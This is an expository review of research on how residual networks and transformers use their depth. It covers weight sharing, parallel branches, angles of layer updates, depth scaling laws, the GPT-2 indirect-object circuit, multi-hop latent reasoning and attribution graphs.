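If later blocks all take the same kind of step, one block applied repeatedly should be able to replace several. Jastrzębski and colleagues tested this by applying the last block of a trained 110-layer ResNet 20 extra times. The state grew out of control until they scaled down the block's output. With scaling, the training loss fell from 0.0012 to 0.0010, but the test loss rose. Accuracy on the roughly 51 borderline test images improved from 43% to 53%, a gain of about five images out of 10,000.

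They also trained 110-layer networks in which all the blocks from the fifth onwards in each stage shared their weights. Simple sharing worked badly, because applying the same operation repeatedly made the signal and the gradient explode. It worked better once they gave each step its own batch normalisation and made the blocks' outputs small at the start of training:

| Network | Parameters | Error on CIFAR-10 | Error on CIFAR-100 |
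|---|---|---|---|
| 38 layers, no sharing | 0.57 million | 6.99% | 29.66% |
| 110 layers, shared | 0.57 million | 6.62% | 29.94% |
| 146 layers, shared | 0.57 million | 6.82% | 29.49% |
| 182 layers, shared | 0.58 million | 6.97% | 29.33% |
| 110 layers, no sharing | 1.7 million | 6.13% | 27.54% |

On CIFAR-10, repeating the same blocks gave a little under half the improvement of adding 72 layers with their own weights. Repeating them more times lost most of that gain. On CIFAR-100, more repetition helped slightly, but the network without weight sharing did much better than all the others. Repeating the same step can therefore do some of what the later blocks do, but most of the benefit of depth in this experiment came from blocks that could differ.

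### Replacing depth with parallel branches

If layers mainly average, it shouldn't matter much whether they run one after another or side by side. In *Multi-Residual Networks*, Masoud Abdi and Saeid Nahavandi tested this by giving each residual block several branches that read the same input and add their outputs together. They compared shallow networks of this kind with 110-layer ResNets on CIFAR-10, keeping the total at about 1.7 million parameters:

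| Network | Branches per block | Blocks in a row | Test error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 layers | 23 | 3 | 7.37% |
| 14 layers | 10 | 6 | 6.42% |
| 110 layers, original ResNet | 1 | 54 | 6.61% |
| 110 layers, pre-activation ResNet | 1 | 54 | 6.37% |

In a pre-activation network, normalisation and the ReLU come before each convolution instead of after it. The 14-layer network nearly matched the pre-activation version and beat the original, although no signal in it can pass through more than six blocks. Abdi and Nahavandi took this result as support for the ensemble view.

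They also argued that the number of paths matters, and counted 2⁶⁰ in the 14-layer network because each of its 60 branches can be on or off. But each path goes through at most one branch per block, just as it goes through at most one attention head per layer in a transformer. Counted this way, the 14-layer network has 11⁶ paths, or about 1.8 million. The 110-layer ResNet has ten billion times as many, so the number of paths can't explain why the two perform alike.

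The match itself is less close than it appears. Abdi and Nahavandi took the figure of 6.37% from an earlier paper. When they trained the pre-activation network themselves, the median error over five runs was 6.02%, or about 40 fewer mistakes on the 10,000 test images than the 14-layer network made. In the same series of runs, they compared deep networks with shallower ones that had four branches per block:

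| Parameters | Deep network | Error | Four-branch network | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.29 million | 24 layers | 7.75% | 8 layers | 9.28% |
| 1.0 million | 68 layers | 6.27% | 20 layers | 6.31% |
| 1.7 million | 110 layers | 6.02% | 30 layers | 5.89% |

Parallel branches were clearly worse at 8 layers, about equal at 20 and slightly better at 30. Abdi and Nahavandi put the threshold at about 20 layers for this dataset and type of block. Their ImageNet results show a similar pattern. An 18-layer, two-branch network had higher error than a 34-layer ResNet (27.39% against 26.73%), while a 101-layer, two-branch network had slightly lower error than a 200-layer ResNet (21.53% against 21.66%).

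The first 20 or so layers seem to need to run in sequence, which suggests that they build on one another. Beyond that, running layers in sequence rather than in parallel adds little on these image tasks. This fits both averaging and refinement in small steps. If each block barely changes the state, the next block produces nearly the same output whether it reads the state before or after that change, so running the two in parallel makes little difference. The branches also add width, since ten small branches side by side are roughly one block with a middle layer ten times wider. The experiment therefore shows that width can replace depth past a certain point, but it doesn't show why.

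### Small, even updates in language models

Liu, Kangaslahti and colleagues (2026) made the most systematic attempt to tell the accounts apart in language models, in *Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar*. They replaced refinement with a narrower idea, procedural assembly, in which the residual stream follows a smooth curve from input to output and the layers approximate the curve with a series of short straight steps. They call the other two accounts ensemble averaging and compositional assembly.

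They ran web text through the models and measured, for each token, the angle between the stream before and after each layer. An angle ignores the length of the vectors, which suits transformers because they normalise the stream before reading it. In the 24-layer Pythia-410m, the first and last layers each turned the stream by nearly 90 degrees. The layers between them usually turned it by about 26 degrees (0.45 radians) each.

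Liu and colleagues expected composition to produce a different pattern. If layers build up levels of abstraction, simple tokens should need only the lower levels, so their updates should stop early while those of harder tokens continue. To look for groups of tokens, they described each token by its 24 angles and applied principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which data vary most. One group, about 99.6% of tokens, received similar updates throughout the middle layers, and the other 0.4% stopped changing early. The tokens they checked in the small group were the first tokens of documents, which have no context to process.

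Across the Pythia family, the average angle in the middle layers also shrank as models got deeper, roughly in inverse proportion to the number of layers. All the middle layers made smaller updates in deeper models. If a deeper model simply added new processing stages on top of a shallower one, its early layers should make updates as large as before. Averaging requires smaller updates, because a network that adds its layers' outputs at full strength doesn't average them, as the expansion in λ shows.

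The first and last layers were an exception. They turned the stream by about the same large angle regardless of the model's depth, so they seem to do fixed jobs that models of any depth need. This is consistent with the damage that deleting the first layer does. The Qwen-2.5 models behaved much like Pythia. In Meta's OPT models, the last layer didn't turn the stream by a large angle on average, and Liu and colleagues suspect that the last few layers share that job.

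These findings count against composition as Liu and colleagues define it, where each layer adds a new level of abstraction. They are much weaker evidence about whether later layers use earlier results, because angles measure how much a layer changes the residual stream, while using earlier results depends on what the layer reads. For example, a previous-token head may rotate the stream only slightly when it writes the label that an induction head uses. Every token could also receive equally large updates in a model where many layers rely on earlier ones in this way.

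To distinguish averaging from movement along a smooth curve, they measured the angle between neighbouring updates. Steps along a smooth curve should point in similar directions, but the directions of neighbouring updates in Pythia were only weakly related. The size of the steps is also evidence against a smooth curve. Twenty-two middle layers each turn the stream by 26 degrees, for a total of about 570 degrees. Since no two vectors can be more than 180 degrees apart, many of the steps must reverse earlier ones or turn in a different direction.

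Pure averaging would also require the layers' errors to be independent. Patrawala and colleagues found neighbouring layers that corrected each other. Their errors weren't independent, so they were doing some refining too.

### Loss and depth

Liu and colleagues then estimated how fast a language model's loss falls as it gets deeper. They split the loss into four parts:

L = c₁/m^a + c₂/ℓ^b + c₃/D^d + L₀

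Here m is the width (how many numbers the residual stream holds per token), ℓ is the number of layers, D is the amount of training text, and L₀ is the loss that no model can avoid, because text is partly unpredictable. The exponent b sets how quickly the part of the loss due to depth falls as layers are added. If that part is 0.12 at 12 layers and b is 1, it falls to 0.06 at 24 layers and 0.03 at 48. If b is 3, it falls to 0.015 at 24 layers and 0.002 at 48.

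They fitted the formula to 203 measurements from the Chinchilla models, which Google DeepMind trained in many sizes to study scaling. Other researchers had reconstructed the measurements from the published paper. The fitted exponents were 1.2 ± 0.3 for depth, 0.98 ± 0.08 for width and 0.30 ± 0.01 for data, and the formula's average error was 0.4%. When they counted ℓ − 2 layers, to leave out the unusual first and last ones, the depth exponent became 1.1 ± 0.2. Loss therefore falls roughly as one over depth.

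The formula could fit closely without separating depth from width correctly. In the Chinchilla models, depth grew roughly as the 0.67th power of width, so a term that falls as ℓ^−1.2 also falls as about m^−0.8. That is hard to distinguish from the width term, m^−0.98, which is probably why the depth exponent is the least certain of the three. Models of different depths but the same width would test the depth term much better.

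Liu and colleagues left out the 40 measurements with the highest loss, most of them from early in training, and report that the exponents changed little when they left out more. Their two estimates of the error in the depth exponent disagree. The main fit gives an error of 0.3, while refitting the formula to 200 random resamplings of the data gave an exponent of 1.01 with a spread of only 0.02. The wider range is safer, and it still excludes an exponent of 3.

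The fit also agrees with earlier work. If loss falls as one over width and one over depth, the best way to add parameters is to increase both in proportion. The part of the loss that depends on model size then falls as one over the cube root of the number of parameters. This is an exponent of about 0.33, and the original Chinchilla study found 0.34.

The formula describes models that trained successfully, but very deep transformers of the original design often failed to train. Yu and Zhang (2026), in *Why "Classic" Transformers Are Shallow and A Depth-Enabling Technique*, attribute this to repeated attention making the tokens increasingly alike, so adding depth can fail for reasons unrelated to averaging.

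### Separating averaging from smooth steps

An exponent near 1 isn't enough to identify the mechanism, so Liu and colleagues built a toy model in which they controlled what the network had to learn. They fed random inputs to a "teacher" network with 128 residual blocks and random weights, which computed probabilities over 128 outputs. They then trained "student" networks with 6 to 48 blocks to reproduce these probabilities. Teachers and students had the same width and no attention layers, so a student's remaining error came mainly from having too few blocks or too little training.

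In one type of teacher, every block has the same weights, so the state follows a smooth curve that a student can follow in longer steps. In the other, each block has its own random weights, so the state moves like a random walk, with no smooth curve to follow. The student then does best when each of its blocks approximates the teacher's entire transformation and contributes a fraction of it.

The two cases predict different exponents. In the averaging case, each of ℓ blocks contributes 1/ℓ of the answer with an error of about e/ℓ. Independent errors partly cancel, so their total grows with the square root of the number of blocks:

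√ℓ × e/ℓ = e/√ℓ

Near its minimum, the loss grows with the square of the error and is therefore proportional to 1/ℓ. Quadrupling the number of blocks halves the error and quarters the loss.

On a smooth curve, a straight step of length 1/ℓ misses the curve by an amount proportional to 1/ℓ². If the misses are independent, they add up to √ℓ/ℓ², or 1/ℓ^1.5, and the loss is proportional to 1/ℓ³. If all the misses point the same way, they add up to 1/ℓ and the loss falls as 1/ℓ². The experiments mostly matched these predictions:

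| Teacher | Student | Predicted exponent | Measured exponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same weights in every block | Ordinary, well trained | 3 (2 if misses align) | About 3 |
| Same weights in every block | Ordinary, not fully trained | About 1 | About 1 |
| Different weights in each block | Ordinary | 1 | About 1 |
| Same weights in every block | Blocks that also estimate the halfway point | 5 (4 if misses align) | About 4 |
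| Different weights in each block | Blocks that also estimate the halfway point | 1 | About 1 |

The last two rows are a good check. A block that estimates the state halfway through its step follows a curve more accurately, so it should help only if there is a curve to follow, and it did help.

The updates in students of the random-walk teacher also resembled those in real language models. Each block turned the state by a similar angle, the angles shrank in proportion to depth, and neighbouring updates were nearly at right angles. Liu and colleagues conclude that language models probably reduce their loss by averaging over similar layers.

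Smooth refinement could still explain the Chinchilla fit if the models were not fully trained. In the second row of the table, students of the smooth teacher also had an exponent near 1 when training was incomplete, and training was very slow when the teacher gave nearly all the probability to a few outputs. Next-token prediction has many such cases, and the Chinchilla data include models trained on different amounts of text. Liu and colleagues reject this explanation because they want to describe fully trained models, for which smooth steps predict an exponent of 3. Their argument works only if the models behind the fit were close to fully trained.

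Neighbouring updates were more closely aligned in students of the smooth teacher, but the angles between them were still far from zero. Liu and colleagues suggest that limited training or symmetries in the network may explain this. A large angle between neighbouring updates in a language model is therefore only moderate evidence against smooth refinement.

The toy model doesn't test composition. Liu and colleagues had already set composition aside because of the angles, and they designed the teachers to separate the two remaining accounts. They also scaled down the teacher's blocks to keep the whole transformation moderate in size, which makes each block depend only weakly on the others. Training students of different depths on a teacher whose later blocks need specific results from earlier ones would show whether the students can learn such chains, and what exponent that produces.

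### Averaging within groups of layers

Liu and colleagues acknowledge that they based their formula for the loss on earlier findings and didn't derive it from first principles. They also say they can't rule out other mechanisms that would produce the same exponent and similar updates. They note that their angles describe layers statistically and don't show what any single layer does, and that interactions between width, depth and the amount of data may matter, especially in small models.

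Layers may also compose in a weaker way, by forming groups. The layers in a group do similar work and average out their errors, while later groups use the results of earlier ones. If a model needs only a few distinct steps, adding layers mainly makes the groups larger, so the loss falls as it would if the layers only averaged, even though later groups depend on earlier ones.

To illustrate this, they gave Pythia-12B the prompt "The Space Needle is in downtown", which should continue with "Seattle". They added noise to the embeddings of the landmark's name, which made the model fail. They then restored the correct state at one layer and one token at a time and measured how far the probability of "Seattle" recovered. It recovered when they restored the name's tokens in an earlier group of layers or "downtown" in a later group. The model seems to retrieve facts about the Space Needle first and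 then pick out the city.

The order of the two groups is good evidence for composition, but the evidence for averaging inside each group is weak. The restored state is the running sum, which includes everything that earlier layers wrote, so restoring it at many layers would help even if a single layer had supplied the fact. Liu and colleagues rely instead on the uneven recovery from layer to layer, which they take as a sign of noisy, redundant work. They tested only one sentence, and only one model was usable because the five smaller Pythia models they tried gave "Seattle" almost no probability even without the noise.

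They compared their result with published traces for GPT-2-XL (48 layers), GPT-J (28) and GPT-NeoX-20B (44), and found that the groups took up roughly the same share of the layers in each model. This is consistent with extra depth enlarging existing groups, though the models differ in more than depth.

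## Which predictions need long chains of layers?

Predicting the city of the Space Needle seems to take two steps in order, because a model has to retrieve something about the Space Needle before it can pick out the city. Within a single forward pass, a sublayer can use only what earlier sublayers have written to the residual stream. If a task has k steps and each needs the result of the one before, the network needs at least k successive sublayers. An attention sublayer can feed the MLP in its own layer, so one layer may fit an attention step followed by an MLP step, but k such steps that all need attention take at least k layers.

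This minimum holds only if the steps depend on one another. A model may have memorised the combined answer, which turns two steps into one. It may also be able to regroup the steps. Adding eight numbers one at a time takes seven additions in sequence, but adding them in pairs, and then adding the results in pairs, takes three rounds.

In *Do Transformers Use Their Depth Adaptively?*, Curth, Lawrence and colleagues (2026) contrast theoretical work that treats depth as the bottleneck for multi-step reasoning with the finding that later layers contribute little on average. They suggest that a model could use some of its depth only for harder tasks, which an average over many tokens might miss. Suppose 10 tokens in 1,000 need a long chain, and breaking the chain raises their loss from 0.1 to 5 while the loss on the other 990 stays at 2. The average loss rises by only 2.5%, from 1.98 to 2.03,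 although the model now fails on all ten.

### A chain of four attention heads

*Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) traced one such chain head by head in the 12-layer GPT-2 small, using path patching, which changes one route at a time. The paper studied sentences like "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to", where the right continuation is "Mary", the indirect object. The score was the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John".

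To test whether head A matters through a later head B, the experimenter proceeds as follows:

1. Run the model on the original sentence and on a version with three unrelated names, and save every head's output from both runs.
2. Run the original sentence again with A's output taken from the altered sentence and all other heads held at their original outputs. Record the input that B now receives.
3. Run the original sentence once more, give B the recorded input, and let everything after B respond normally.

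If the score falls from 3 to 1, the route from A to B accounts for 2 of the 3 points. The route may pass through MLPs, which respond normally in step 2, but not through any other head. Wang and colleagues started from the logits and worked backwards, looking for the heads that affected the score directly, then for the heads that affected those, and so on. They ended up with 26 heads in seven classes:

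| Class | Heads | Layers | Role |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous-token heads | 2 | 3, 5 | Mark the word after the first "John" as following "John" |
| Duplicate-token heads | 3 | 1, 4 | Detect at the second "John" that the name has occurred before |
| Induction heads | 4 | 6, 7 | Detect the same repetition by finding the previous-token heads' mark |
| S-inhibition heads | 4 | 8, 9 | Carry this signal to the last word and turn the name movers away from "John" |
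| Name-mover heads | 3 | 10, 11 | Attend to "Mary" and raise its logit |
| Negative name-mover heads | 2 | 11, 12 | Lower the logit of the name that the name movers promote |
| Backup name-mover heads | 8 | 10–12 | Take over when the name movers are missing |

The longest chain runs through four attention heads in sequence: previous-token, induction, S-inhibition and name-mover. A shorter one runs from a duplicate-token head through an S-inhibition head to a name-mover head. Both descriptions leave out any MLPs along the way.

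As with induction heads, freezing the attention patterns would hide most of this chain, because the S-inhibition heads change the name movers' queries. The answer would then seem to come from one head copying "Mary".

Wang and colleagues tested whether the 26 heads reproduce the model's behaviour, whether any important heads were missing, and whether any of the 26 were unnecessary. The results supported their explanation but showed gaps in it. The circuit also describes only one narrow task, on which *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) measured GPT-2 small's accuracy at 79.7%.

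### Chaining two facts

One way to test the serial argument in larger models is to ask questions that combine facts from the model's memory. To complete "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is", a model has to find John Lennon before it can look up Yoko Ono, unless it has learned the combination directly. Researchers call each lookup a hop, and call the process latent reasoning when the model answers without writing out any steps.

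In *Hopping Too Late*, Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024) generated 82,020 two-hop questions from the Wikidata database and tested six models. They discarded questions that a model could still answer with part of the question removed, such as "Imagine" or "the performer of", because the model was then guessing or taking a shortcut.

To find out when a model had the intermediate answer, they used a method called Patchscopes. It copies the residual stream from one token and layer into a separate prompt that leads the model to describe whatever the copied vector represents. If the model then names Lennon, the answer was available at that layer. The table gives the average layer at which each answer first appeared, for questions that the models got right:

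| Model | Layers | First answer, at "Imagine" | First answer, at the last word | Final answer, at the last word |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 32 | 8.9 | 15.3 | 16.2 |
| Llama 2 13B | 40 | 7.7 | 18.2 | 16.9 |
| Llama 3 8B | 32 | 8.9 | 14.3 | 13.5 |
| Llama 3 70B | 80 | 27.1 | 35.2 | 30.7 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 32 | 5.4 | 11.4 | 14.1 |
| Pythia 12B | 36 | 5.0 | 12.2 | 13.5 |

In every model, the first answer appeared at "Imagine" 4 to 9 layers before the final answer appeared at the last word, which is the order a two-step computation requires. Biran and colleagues could detect the first answer at "Imagine" in only 41 to 78% of cases, including questions the models got wrong. Patchscopes can miss information that the model uses, so they treat such figures as lower bounds.

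In the last two columns, three of the six models show the final answer appearing at the last word earlier, on average, than the first answer. This may mean little, because each average includes only the questions where Patchscopes found the answer, so the two averages cover different sets of questions. It could also mean that the model can sometimes look up Lennon's wife without first passing "Lennon" to the last word in a readable form.

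They then looked at questions where a model gave each fact correctly on its own but failed to combine them. They suspected that the model had found the first answer too late, when the remaining layers no longer held the second fact. In a test they call back-patching, they copied the stream at one token from a later layer into an earlier layer at the same token and ran the model on from there, which gave it another pass through some of its layers. Back-patching produced the right answer in 32 to 66% of the failed cases, depending on the model and the token.

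The result supports the idea that models run out of suitable layers, but a few of the successes may be lucky. A question counted as fixed if any combination of source and target layer worked, and a 32-layer model has 496 combinations. The direct evidence that the first answer appears too late is also mixed. On average, it appeared later in failed cases in four models, but slightly earlier in the other two.

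Two studies that control which facts a model learns add some support. *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024) fine-tuned models, including Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o, on invented facts. The models couldn't combine two invented facts but could sometimes combine one with a fact they already knew. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) found that models generalised reliably when the second hop resembled those in their training data but failed otherwise, even though they knew both facts.

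Both results make sense if the second lookup happens in later layers and training stores a fact in those layers only when the model has had to use it there. A newly learned fact might then be available for a first hop but not for a second. This is only one possible explanation, and it concerns where the model stores facts as much as how many layers it has.

### Three and four hops

If models worked through longer questions one hop at a time, each extra hop should push the final answer to a later layer. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Layer-Order Inversion*, found the opposite when they applied Patchscopes to MQuAKE, the collection of linked-fact questions that Csordás and colleagues also used. The table shows the average layer at which answers first appeared in Llama 3 8B, for questions where the model got every part right:

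| Hops | Questions | First intermediate answer, at the subject | Final answer, at the last word |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 609 | 4.6 | 10.1 |
| 3 | 330 | 4.1 | 4.6 |
| 4 | 275 | 5.6 | 4.2 |

With four hops, the final answer appeared before the first intermediate one, which couldn't happen if the model computed strictly one hop at a time. The proposed alternative is that early MLP layers recall many related facts at once, at several tokens, and later attention layers select the relevant ones. Many short paths would then supply the candidates for later layers to choose from.

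But being able to read an answer from the stream at layer 4 doesn't show that the model worked it out there. If a question ends by asking for a continent or an official language, only a few answers are plausible, and its wording may suggest one. Liu, Liu and colleagues compare this early signal to intuition, and found that it had more influence in weaker models and on questions with more hops. They selected questions for which the model answered all the parts correctly, but this doesn't exclude guessable questions. The filter in *Hopping Too Late* was meant to exclude them. The other model they tested, GPT-J, did not show the full reversal. On its 42 four-hop questions, the first intermediate answer appeared at layer 5.4 and the final answer at layer 9.5.

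In tests that make guessing harder, accuracy falls steeply with each hop. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, built questions such as "What element has atomic number (the age at which Tesla died)?" and required models to answer immediately. It designed the questions so that always giving the most common answer would score below 5%.

| Model | Two hops | Three hops |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 9.7% | 3.9% |
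| Claude Opus 4 | 31% | 7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 60% | 34% |

On four hops, every model was at or near chance. The Gemini figures are less certain than the others because that model has no setting to turn off reasoning, and there is a small chance that the workaround used in the test left some hidden reasoning.

Depth can't fully explain the decline, because text that carried no information helped. Showing the models a count from 1 to 300 before they answered raised Gemini 3 Pro's score from 46% to 60% on two hops and from 18% to 34% on three. Extra tokens give the model more positions to work on in parallel but add no layers, and the last token can still use only what earlier layers have produced.

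Redwood Research also gave Claude Opus 4.5 a table of every possible fact for each hop, so that the model only had to match strings. With the problem repeated several times in the prompt, it answered every two- and three-hop question correctly and over 75% of the four-hop ones. The model therefore has enough layers for four dependent lookups, at least when the facts are in the prompt. Recalling a fact from memory at the right depth seems to be harder.

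Serial steps are still harder for models than parallel ones. Models were better at adding up several separately recalled numbers, such as an atomic number and a composer's age at death, than at chaining as many lookups.

### Family stories of different lengths

Csordás et al. and Hu et al. found that models do not use more of their depth on harder problems. Curth et al. suspected that these comparisons had defined difficulty too loosely and averaged over too many tokens. They used short family stories in which the number of steps is known and the answer is one token. For example, if Michael has a son, John, and John has a sister, Elizabeth, the model has to complete "Therefore, Elizabeth is Michael's" with "daughter". The stories linked 2 to 10 relations, with 100 stories of each length and 14 possible answers.

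The experiments covered GPT-2, Pythia, Phi, Qwen and Llama models with 117 million to 14 billion parameters. The logit lens showed at which layer the right answer became readable. The patching experiments changed one relation in a story and then restored the original state at one token and one layer. If restoring the state of the changed word at layer 10 no longer brings back the original prediction, information from that word has already moved to later tokens.

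The evidence from pretrained models was modest. In four of the larger models, including Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, the right answer became readable several layers earlier for short stories than for long ones. Most smaller models showed no such difference and did poorly at every length. In the patching tests, models generally passed on information about each relation at earlier layers when the story was longer.

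Curth and colleagues take this to mean that models spend more layers combining information in longer stories. The patching results only partly support this. In stories about siblings only, the information also reached the final token earlier, so the process may have started sooner without taking more layers. In stories with more varied relations, the process started sooner but did not finish sooner, which fits their interpretation better.

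They also trained GPT-2 and Pythia models on 1,000 stories in two ways. Full fine-tuning changed all the parameters, while a lighter method called LoRA made small changes to the attention sublayers only. Both kinds of model learned to solve new stories of the lengths they had trained on, but they used their layers differently:

| | LoRA | Full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Layer at which the answer becomes readable | About the same for all story lengths | Later for longer stories |
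| Layers spent combining relations | More for longer stories | More for longer stories, and many more overall |
| Stories of 11 to 15 relations | Solved without loss of accuracy | Accuracy fell |
| General language ability | Mostly kept, except in smaller Pythia models | Lost |

Training can therefore teach a transformer to use more of its layers for longer chains, as Csordás and colleagues found with small models trained on arithmetic. But a model that also has to predict ordinary text has fewer layers available for this, since it uses its early layers to work out what the words mean. Curth and colleagues suggest that the fully trained models failed on longer stories because they were already using all their layers for the lengths in their training set.

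The results for LoRA show why the number of steps in a problem doesn't reliably predict the number of layers it needs. A story with 15 relations takes 14 combinations, and the smallest models have only 12 layers. If these models solved the longest stories as well as the larger ones did, they can't have made only one combination per layer. They could have combined neighbouring relations in pairs, which takes four rounds. They could also have used shortcuts, since the longest stories contain a higher share of siblings, and adding a sibling to a chain usually doesn't change the answer.

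Curth and colleagues also applied the older measures, the size and direction of each layer's update, to the same stories. In the pretrained models, the differences between short and long stories were small and inconsistent across model families. The differences were clearer in the fine-tuned models, so these measures can detect extra depth when a model uses a lot of it, but they may miss smaller amounts.

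### Route lengths in attribution graphs

In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) measured path length in an 18-layer Anthropic language model, though in a different unit. They trained a substitute for the model's MLPs that is built from features, units that are active on only a few tokens and are often interpretable. For a given prompt, they drew an attribution graph. Its nodes include the input tokens, the active features and the possible next tokens, and its edges show how much each node contributes to a later one.

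The length of a route is the number of edges from an input token to a logit, so a direct connection has length 1. The strength of a route is the product of its edge weights, after scaling each node's inputs so that they add up to 1. If a logit gets 60% of its input directly from tokens and 40% from features whose only inputs are tokens, the average length weighted by strength is 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 2, or 1.4.

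The average path length was 3.7 when each feature could write only to its own layer and 2.3 when features could write to all later layers. Ameisen and colleagues report these figures for two graphs of one prompt, an analogy about capital cities, so they may not be typical of other text.

Both graphs describe the same model and the same prompt, so the difference comes from the substitute. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", the graph with single-layer features contained a seven-edge path consisting only of Copenhagen features, each activating the next. The other graph merged them into features at layer 1. This is a fair simplification if the layers only repeat one computation. But the longer graph also showed Copenhagen and Denmark features reinforcing each other, which the shorter one omitted. If the model does the same, the shorter graph is wrong about how the model reaches the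 answer.

Two features of the method also make routes look shorter than they are. The graph represents whatever the substitute fails to reproduce as error nodes, which have no inputs, so routes can't be traced back through them. Longer routes are more likely to contain an error node and drop out of the average. The graphs also use frozen attention patterns, so when a prediction depends on induction, they show only a direct edge from the earlier name.

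An edge can also contain several attention heads in sequence. The number of possible head sequences between two features grows exponentially with the number of layers between them, as Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) point out in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*. They therefore placed features in the residual stream at every layer, so that no edge can pass through more than one head in a row, and traced each head's attention scores back to pairs of features. This recovered the previous-token step that the earlier graphs had missed. Counting edges in the new graphs doesn't measure length any better, though, because every route has one edge for each layer it crosses, whether or not that layer does anything useful.

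### When a small update decides the answer

Studies that measure updates by their size can miss a small update that changes the prediction. Suppose the residual stream at the last word has length 100 and favours "John" over "Mary" by 0.5 logits. A late head then adds a vector of length 2 in the direction that separates the two names. This turns the stream by only about one degree, but it moves the difference by 2 logits, so "Mary" now leads by 1.5. Its share of the two names' combined probability rises from 38% to 82%.

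The indirect-object circuit also shows that a network can depend on a chain of steps and still work after most single-layer deletions. Each step in the chain has at least two heads, often in different layers, and the name movers have eight backups, so removing one layer weakens a step without necessarily breaking the chain. Kamath and colleagues found the same redundancy in Claude 3.5 Haiku. To stop the model from completing a repeated name, they had to intervene on roughly 3 to 10% of its heads, which they attributed to the Hydra effect. Robustness to deletion is therefore weaker evidence against composition than it first seems.

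For much ordinary prediction, a small part of the network may be enough. *Tracing Computation Density in LLMs* (Kervadec, Lysova and colleagues, 2026) estimated which part of a given size best approximates the full model's output. A small part, mostly components in early layers, could reproduce the top of the output distribution, which contains the most likely tokens. But a close match there could still wrongly rank "John" above "Mary" if both names are among the likely tokens and only a later step separates them.

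Researchers designed the sentences and questions in these studies to require several steps, so the results don't show how often ordinary text needs long chains. The chains are also not very long. The indirect-object chain has four heads in a 12-layer model, and the best model in Redwood Research's test answered three-hop questions correctly from memory about a third of the time. A single hop can take many layers. In Llama 3 70B, the first answer appeared only around layer 27, but those layers could be retrieving one fact gradually instead of taking 27 dependent steps.
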